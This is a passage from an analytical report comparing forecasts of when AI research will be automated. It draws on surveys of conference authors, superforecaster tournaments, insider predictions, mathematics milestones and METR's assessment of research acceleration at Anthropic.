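Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the required uplift is 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This date depends heavily on how much AI helps now. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Using it delays the date by about two years, to spring 2030.

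The estimate of the doubling time relied largely on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported how much AI sped up their own coding. The speedup they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues suspected that the staff overestimated the speedup, and Kokotajlo used a much longer doubling time. The forecast still depends partly on company insiders, since some of its main data are their impressions of their own work.

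### The move to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately and substantially slowed down. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, which should be an easier milestone than SAR, had been January 2030.

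The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on experiments, which don't speed up as much as employees do.

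They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
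| A simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree well, but several depend on the same evidence. Staff reports, Anthropic's figures on automation and METR's estimate all come from work at one company, so a misjudgement there could shift most of the dates together. METR's estimate is also rough, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, with the same 80% share, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

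The February 2027 date deserves the least confidence. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Keeping only the simulated futures with that speed-up means relying on cases that were very unlikely under the model, even though the surprise suggests that the model itself is wrong somewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. In a typical one of these futures, AI systems already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is a strong assumption, given that OpenAI reported that month that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

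The evidence supports a move towards earlier dates even without the full model, because the straight-line method still gives 2027 without assuming that automation will speed progress up any further. But the group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors. The date moved by more than two years in under three months, which suggests it could change a lot again after the next important report, in either direction.

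Deliberate delays, which insiders such as Amodei are asking for, could make the forecast hard to judge later, but small ones would not matter much. Amodei's proposal includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would postpone SAR by about two months, even if companies applied it to every improvement from January 2027. If SAR had still not arrived in 2030, such a rule could explain only a small part of the error.

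### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil therefore takes the insiders' view seriously. Full automation includes AI research, so Erdil's median date for automating AI research can be no later than 2040.

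The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more sceptical, with medians of 2050 and 2047. It answered in spring 2026, before the summer and autumn news that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. But Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was already mid-2030 that April, so the two groups probably reached very different conclusions from much the same public evidence.

### Matching the definitions

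The next table compares these milestones with the surveys' definition of a fully automatable occupation. For conference authors, it gives the date range implied by their 2023 answers about HLMI and about writing a machine learning paper.

| Milestone | What AI must achieve | Role of people | Must it be cheaper than people? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher as a fully automatable occupation | Do the job better than human workers | None | Yes | About 2040–2047 (conference authors) |
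| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Advance AI research | Supervision | Not stated | March 2028 (goal) |
| Clark's milestone | Create its own successor | None | Not stated | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| SAR | Outdo a team of the best human researchers | None | Only if cost affects the company's choice | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Not stated | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |
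| The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not stated | Not stated | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

SAR is the closest match to the occupation in the surveys. Its quality standard is higher than the surveys', because the machines have to beat the world's best researchers rather than ordinary ones. Its cost standard is looser, because a company might prefer automated researchers that cost more than people if they worked much faster. The difference in cost is unlikely to add many years, because AI researchers are highly paid and the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen quickly.

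With definitions matched in this way, conference authors' forecasts fall in the 2040s, roughly 13 to 20 years after the AI Futures Project's 2027. Without matching, the gap between the 2016 survey's dates for AI researcher and 2027 was about 70 years or more. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how the surveys asked about occupations.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect the age of the survey. Conference authors answered in October 2023, when their forecast dates were already getting earlier, and they might give a much earlier date today. But a newer survey might not close the gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in 2026 and still gave dates around 2050. The panel's milestone resembles TED-AI but is less demanding on quality, yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI about an even chance of arriving more than twenty years before the panel's median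 date.

No comparable gap can be calculated for OpenAI's goal, because a supervised system in March 2028 would be consistent with the occupation becoming fully automatable in 2029 or in 2045, depending on how hard the supervisors' part of the work turns out to be to automate. Clark's forecast does conflict with the conference authors' dates, unless a model could create its successor while remaining worse or more expensive than people at much of the job.

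The forecasts are closer together when compared as probabilities for the next few years. In 2023, the aggregate forecast of conference authors was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Erdil gives a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Clark gives at least a 60% chance of AI that can build its successor before 2029. Clark's milestone requires mastery of only one field, so a person could consistently accept both estimates.

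## How earlier forecasts have fared

No forecast for the occupation of AI researcher has come due yet. But in 2016 and 2023, conference authors also predicted dates for dozens of smaller milestones, and company insiders and professional forecasters made predictions for 2025 and 2026. The outcomes of many of these predictions are now known. Conference authors timed the nearer milestones fairly well until 2023, but they were too optimistic about robots, and their dates for research mathematics were decades too late. The best-known insider predictions mostly came true late, only in part, or only by the company's own measure.

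### Milestones from the surveys

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the 2016 forecasts for individual tasks with what AI could do by March 2023. On Levermore's reading, respondents had expected 9 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Totals can match even if the forecasts were wrong about which milestones would come first, so a Brier score is a stricter test. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

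B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here pᵢ is the probability that respondents gave milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The conference authors did slightly better than that, scoring 0.19, or 0.21 in a second version that Levermore published.

Levermore also tested whether the dates were generally too early or too late. Moving every milestone further away by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them closer by the same factor worsened it to between 0.27 and 0.29. In early 2023, then, conference authors showed no clear tendency to expect AI too soon or too late.

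The next table extends the comparison to December 2026. It includes the research-like tasks from both surveys and a selection of the games, language tasks and physical tasks. The dates are the years in which the aggregate forecasts reached 50%.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2024 | About 2021 |
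| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, given only video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2025 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 2016 | 2024 | Not by 2024 |
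| Truck driver (occupation) | 2016 | 2027 | Not by late 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | 2016 and 2023 | 2059, then 2045 | 2026 for the proofs, open for the rest |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper | 2023 | 2042 | Open |
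| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2023 | 2035 | Open |
| Fine-tune an existing language model | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably 2025 |

A milestone can remain technically unmet after people have lost interest in it, as happened with StarCraft. In 2019 AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat professional players, but it read the game's data directly, and the milestone's wording requires playing from video. Someone who cares mainly about the skill would still count the milestone as reached.

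Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than forecast. Respondents in 2016 predicted that machines would be able to fold laundry in 5.6 years. By 2025 several companies had robots that folded clothes in demonstrations, but more slowly than a shop worker, so the forecast was at least three years too early. The survey's definition allows a task to be feasible before anyone demonstrates it, but a lack of interest can't explain the delay, because many companies have tried to build laundry robots.

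The forecast for truck driving looks like a similar miss. The aggregate date is 2027, but the median respondent in 2016 gave even odds of automation within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Driverless trucks began carrying freight between Texas cities in 2025, but full automation would have to cover the whole job, not just motorway routes in good weather.

These errors matter for AI researcher because they change the order of the tasks. In 2016, respondents expected laundry folding to be automated 38 years before research mathematics. Robots could not fold laundry to the survey's standard in 2025, and machines began proving important theorems in 2026, so laundry folding can have come first by about a year at most. The claim that AI research will be automated late is also about order, since conference authors rank AI researcher after truck driver. That ranking compares intellectual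 work with manual work, and they have badly misjudged the order in another such comparison.

### Mathematics

In the 2023 survey, the task that respondents expected AI to achieve last was solving one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans". The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved by the time of the survey.

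On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI mathematicians, showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

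OpenAI's procedure was close to the survey's description. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company set its model to work on all six remaining problems, and after about 88 hours the agents had solved one. The condition "without more input from humans" was less clearly met. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. Read strictly, the condition rules this out, but a looser reading could allow it because the ideas came from the agents and the researchers only relayed them.

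Human work may also have helped indirectly. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it began after hearing rumours that two of the problems had been solved. The rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Neither point disqualifies the result, because the survey's wording doesn't restrict training data or a laboratory's reasons for trying a problem.

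The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is more famous than Navier–Stokes but fits the survey's wording less well, because the survey asked about machines working alone and the proof was a collaboration. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

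A more generous judge could date the milestone to May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that the model did so without step-by-step human guidance. The problem is long-standing, though less prestigious than the survey's examples. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, earlier that year. Whichever result counts, it would put the milestone in 2026, compared with a forecast of 2050.

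The other mathematical task has two parts. A system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and it must also come up with the theorems. The first part seems to be met, since according to Williams, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026. The second part is less clear, because the famous results all answer questions that people had already asked. Long proofs require many intermediate theorems that nobody has stated before, and Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, but choosing a question that other mathematicians will find interesting is a different skill. It resembles the research taste that many AI researchers expect to be automated last.

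Conference authors surveyed in 2016 expected machines to match the best human competitors on the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90.

A forecast with a 50% date of 2050 does not rule out arrival by 2026, so the size of these errors depends on how much probability the forecasts gave to an early arrival. If the 50% date is m years away, the simple curve 1 − 2^(−t/m) gives a rough estimate of the probability of arrival within t years.

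| Milestone | Years to the 50% date (m) | Years it took (t) | Chance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing open problem (2023 survey) | 27 | 3 | 7% |
| Publishable theorems, proofs only (2023 survey) | 22 | 3 | 9% |
| Publishable theorems, proofs only (2016 survey) | 43.4 | 10 | 15% |
| Putnam competition (2016 survey) | 33.8 | 9.5 | 18% |

By this estimate the forecasts were poor but not absurd, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. The timing of the comparison also exaggerates the pattern. A forecast of 2050 can be shown to be too late in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2050 has passed. Tasks with distant dates that still look hard, such as wiring a house, therefore don't yet count in the respondents' favour.

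Like the conference authors, other forecasters expected slower progress in mathematics. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and prediction markets also gave low odds on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had not foreseen its own result either. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

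The results are weaker evidence about whether the occupation of mathematician could be automated, which would require machines to do the job more cheaply than people. Willison estimates that the text the agents generated across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, and a university could employ many mathematicians for that amount.

### Machine learning papers and replications

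Forecasts for the two tasks closest to an AI researcher's job are harder to score. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers, written entirely by its AI Scientist system, to a workshop at ICLR, one of the conferences in the 2023 survey. One received good enough reviews to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. But Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger batch, and workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does.

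The survey's milestone required only that a system, given a research question, produce a paper that "could be accepted". Leading machine learning conferences accept theoretical papers, in which the study is a proof. AI systems can now resolve famous problems in mathematics, so they can very probably answer some theoretical question about machine learning well enough for a conference. On a lenient reading, AI reached this milestone in 2026, sixteen years ahead of the forecast.

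Most machine learning papers report experiments, however, and respondents presumably had those in mind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. An experimental study takes far longer. If it consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and any failure ruined it, an agent would finish about 0.04% of its attempts. Real agents do better because they can notice a mistake and try again. A rich laboratory can also run thousands of attempts at once, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, and a rare success would be enough to meet the survey's wording.

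The remaining doubt is therefore whether AI can already do an experimental study alone or will need a few more years. In either case, the forecast of 2042 would be much too late. Only an abrupt halt in progress could make it accurate.

The forecast for replication has a clearer test, though an old one. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, in which AI agents had to reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. Doctoral students in machine learning earned 41% on a few of the same papers after 48 hours of work, so the test was hard for people too. The survey instead used the standard of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers repeat published studies each year.

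The 2035 forecast for repeating a published study also looks too late. The AI research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 handles well-defined tasks, and repeating a published study is among the most well-defined tasks in research. But the intern works under human direction, and the survey's wording excludes further help. PaperBench shows that AI had not clearly reached the milestone by early 2025, and the intern shows that AI has since come close.

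Fine-tuning a language model was the easiest of the survey's research tasks. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, includes a very similar task, fine-tuning the early language model GPT-2. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 the best AI system scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts. That score averages only five of the seven problems, so it doesn't prove that the system succeeded at fine-tuning GPT-2, but the survey required only some improvement on a chosen measure.

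### Predictions by company insiders

Few insiders attach dates to their predictions, and fewer still choose dates that have already passed. The table lists four well-known cases.

| Who | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, then working part-time at Google | In 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 to 2026 | Partly true of reading scans, false of the job |
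| Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI | In April 2024: AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, Anthropic | In March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Missed for code in general, closer inside Anthropic |
| Altman, OpenAI | In October 2025: an "intern-level AI research assistant" is plausible by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure |

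Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code it covers. He referred only to "the code" when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Most listeners would have taken this to mean software in general, and AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code by September 2025. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

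Even the narrower version is hard to check, because AI's share of code is difficult to measure. A programmer might ask for a function, reject the first two versions and rewrite a third of the last one. Counting lines would credit AI with most of that function, although the programmer made every decision. An agent can also write many lines that a careful engineer would never have needed. The forecast was right about the direction, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but it was too early for the industry as a whole.

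OpenAI's goal of creating an automated research intern is the insider prediction most relevant to AI research. Altman originally said "we think it is plausible", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), so missing the goal would not have proved him wrong. OpenAI included a definition of "research intern" in its announcement that it had met the goal, and it measured the result itself.

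OpenAI's claim to have built an intern-level system is hard to judge because "intern-level" doesn't specify a success rate. By OpenAI's definition, the intern has to manage some tasks that would occupy a skilled person for days, with a human directing it. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours when they had no help. Both can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and fail many that take hours, and a researcher who directs it can catch mistakes early. A sceptic could still say that a system that fails this often is not an intern, although human interns also need help, and the wording wouldn't settle the disagreement. At the least, OpenAI has a system that does much more research than anything available when Altman set the target.

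Hinton's failed forecast is the most instructive because it concerned a whole occupation. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The technical core of his prediction was that AI would match specialists at reading scans, and it now does for some kinds of scan. But hospitals still train and employ radiologists, who also decide which scans to order, combine them with the patient's history, perform procedures and talk to other doctors. However, Hinton was forecasting someone else's job, and AI researchers know far more about AI research than he knew about radiology.

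*AI 2027*, a scenario written by specialist forecasters, describes events month by month from 2025, which makes it easier to grade than most predictions. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into a year take about 18 months. The scenario was too fast, but its error is small compared with the decades by which conference authors missed on mathematics. Kokotajlo and colleagues were grading their own scenario, though their estimate counted against it.

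These predictions are a poor sample of what insiders believe, and they probably make insiders look rasher than they are. Bold claims by famous people get repeated, while a staff member who privately forecast slow progress in 2024 has left no record. The sample includes no insider who publicly gave a date for a major research ability and turned out to be too pessimistic, although Brown's surprise shows that insiders can underestimate progress.

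### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters have a strong record on politics and economics but have been less accurate on AI. In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament on risks to humanity's survival, in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. Among other things, it asked them when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030.

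In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level. The institute scored the tournament that year and found that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters also gave lower chances than the experts to the scores that AI had reached by mid-2025 on three standard benchmarks.

One olympiad is too little evidence to conclude that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI. But the conference authors surveyed in 2016 made the same kind of error about the Putnam, and superforecasters made it again in 2026 about the Millennium problems. People who forecast from past rates of change were slow to allow for sudden improvement, which happened more than once in mathematics.

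The tournament's longer-range forecasts were also late by today's standards. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. As with conference authors, changing the definition changed the answer considerably. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a forecast that can be checked in four years.

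### Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025

The best comparison of optimists and sceptics comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which asked 421 people to answer the same forecasting questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most were fairly new to AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so the group's timelines were much closer to those of company insiders than to those of conference authors.

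| Question | Latest value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
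| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good, except for Cybench, but some of the accuracy was luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low and those made after it were somewhat too high, so the overall median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right.

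Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Participants expected revenue to roughly triple, but it grew much faster. Part of the gap arose because the starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year even from an up-to-date figure. Participants were also overconfident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench.

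Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the five benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled, so it is no evidence that either group forecasts better.

This result is not very surprising, because people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who expect human-level AI at very different dates, partly because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence of how near it is. A year of benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are self-contained and provide quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once.

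The comparison also leaves out the people whose timelines were furthest from the insiders'. Nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the "later" group consisted mostly of people who expected it in the 2030s. We don't know how accurate the forecasts of someone who expected HLMI in 2090 would have been.

### Why the scores settle so little

The long table of survey milestones looks like more evidence than it is. A single development, the training of large language models, produced the translations, the essays and the Python code, and later versions of the same technology produced the mathematics. Someone who underestimated language models in 2016 was wrong about all of these at once. If n forecasts share a correlation of ρ in their errors, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's general bias as

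n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten milestones are worth 1.8 independent ones, and all 32 milestones from 2016 are worth 1.9. The true correlation is unknown, but adding more tasks of the same kind would hardly help. The robots are valuable mainly because they failed for different reasons.

AI Impacts chose the survey milestones before anyone knew the outcomes, so nobody could select only the forecasts that came true, as someone could with the insider predictions. But the milestones reflect what seemed important at the time. The 2016 list includes several video games and no task that involves running a machine learning experiment. AI Impacts added the two machine learning research tasks in 2023, so there are no older forecasts to compare them with.

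A task is much easier to automate than a whole job. Respondents could be wrong by decades about when AI will prove theorems and still be right that some part of a researcher's work will take a long time to automate, just as radiologists still have jobs even though software can read scans. Of the four occupations in the survey, only truck driver has a forecast date from 2016 that is close enough to test. Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several cities, but people still drive nearly all trucks.

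## Measured automation of research inside the AI companies

The companies' internal records offer another check on the forecasts, because they show how much research AI already does and whether this has sped up progress. The most detailed come from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the code. In autumn 2026 Anthropic seemed to be improving its models about twice as fast as a year or two earlier, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

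### METR's study of Anthropic

The figure for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. Most information about AI development comes from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), which makes an outside study unusually valuable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified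 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's private version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A simple average of benchmark scores wouldn't work, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The index uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. In its standard form, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

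pᵢⱼ = 1 / [1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))]

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Researchers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so they can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

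METR fitted separate straight lines to the scores before and after October 2025. The first rises by about 15 points a year and the second by about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the report. The recent pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval assumes METR's preferred way of building the scale. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The scale matters so much because ability has no natural unit. In the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark counts as about 18 times as much ability as a rise from 50% to 51%. Anthropic's best models now score near 100% on a growing number of the benchmarks, so the recent part of the trend may depend on such small differences in score.

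The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't reproduce the result with the models they have. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the released models alone could reflect a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

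The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before, when AI did far less of the work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One good idea about training can evidently speed progress up that much. But METR's baseline begins at almost the same time, so the recent acceleration is probably an increase over a pace that was already fast.

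### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

Most of the evidence for these claims is secret. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The public version includes the trend in benchmark scores but leaves out the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further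 acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding without those details.

METR's staff saw the missing evidence, but they write that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests that the 80% figure is biased in a particular direction, but it is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

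Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress depends on research labour L and on C, the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive and computing power stayed the same, progress would become about 2.1 times as fast. But the researchers would produce four times as many experiments, so the company would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power to run them. If it also quadrupled its computing power, progress would become four times as fast, and nearly half of that gain (on a multiplicative scale) would come from the extra machines.

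METR's finding about training compute doesn't necessarily rule this out, because experiments also use computing power. If AI makes it worthwhile to buy more computing power, whether to credit AI with that addition is partly a matter of definition. The addition shouldn't count when judging whether machines can replace researchers, so 80% may overstate how far replacement has gone.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a document published in August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

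A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In this case, the company's public statement suggested a smaller speed-up than its private figures did.

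### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind addressed the same question in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), when it released the model in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

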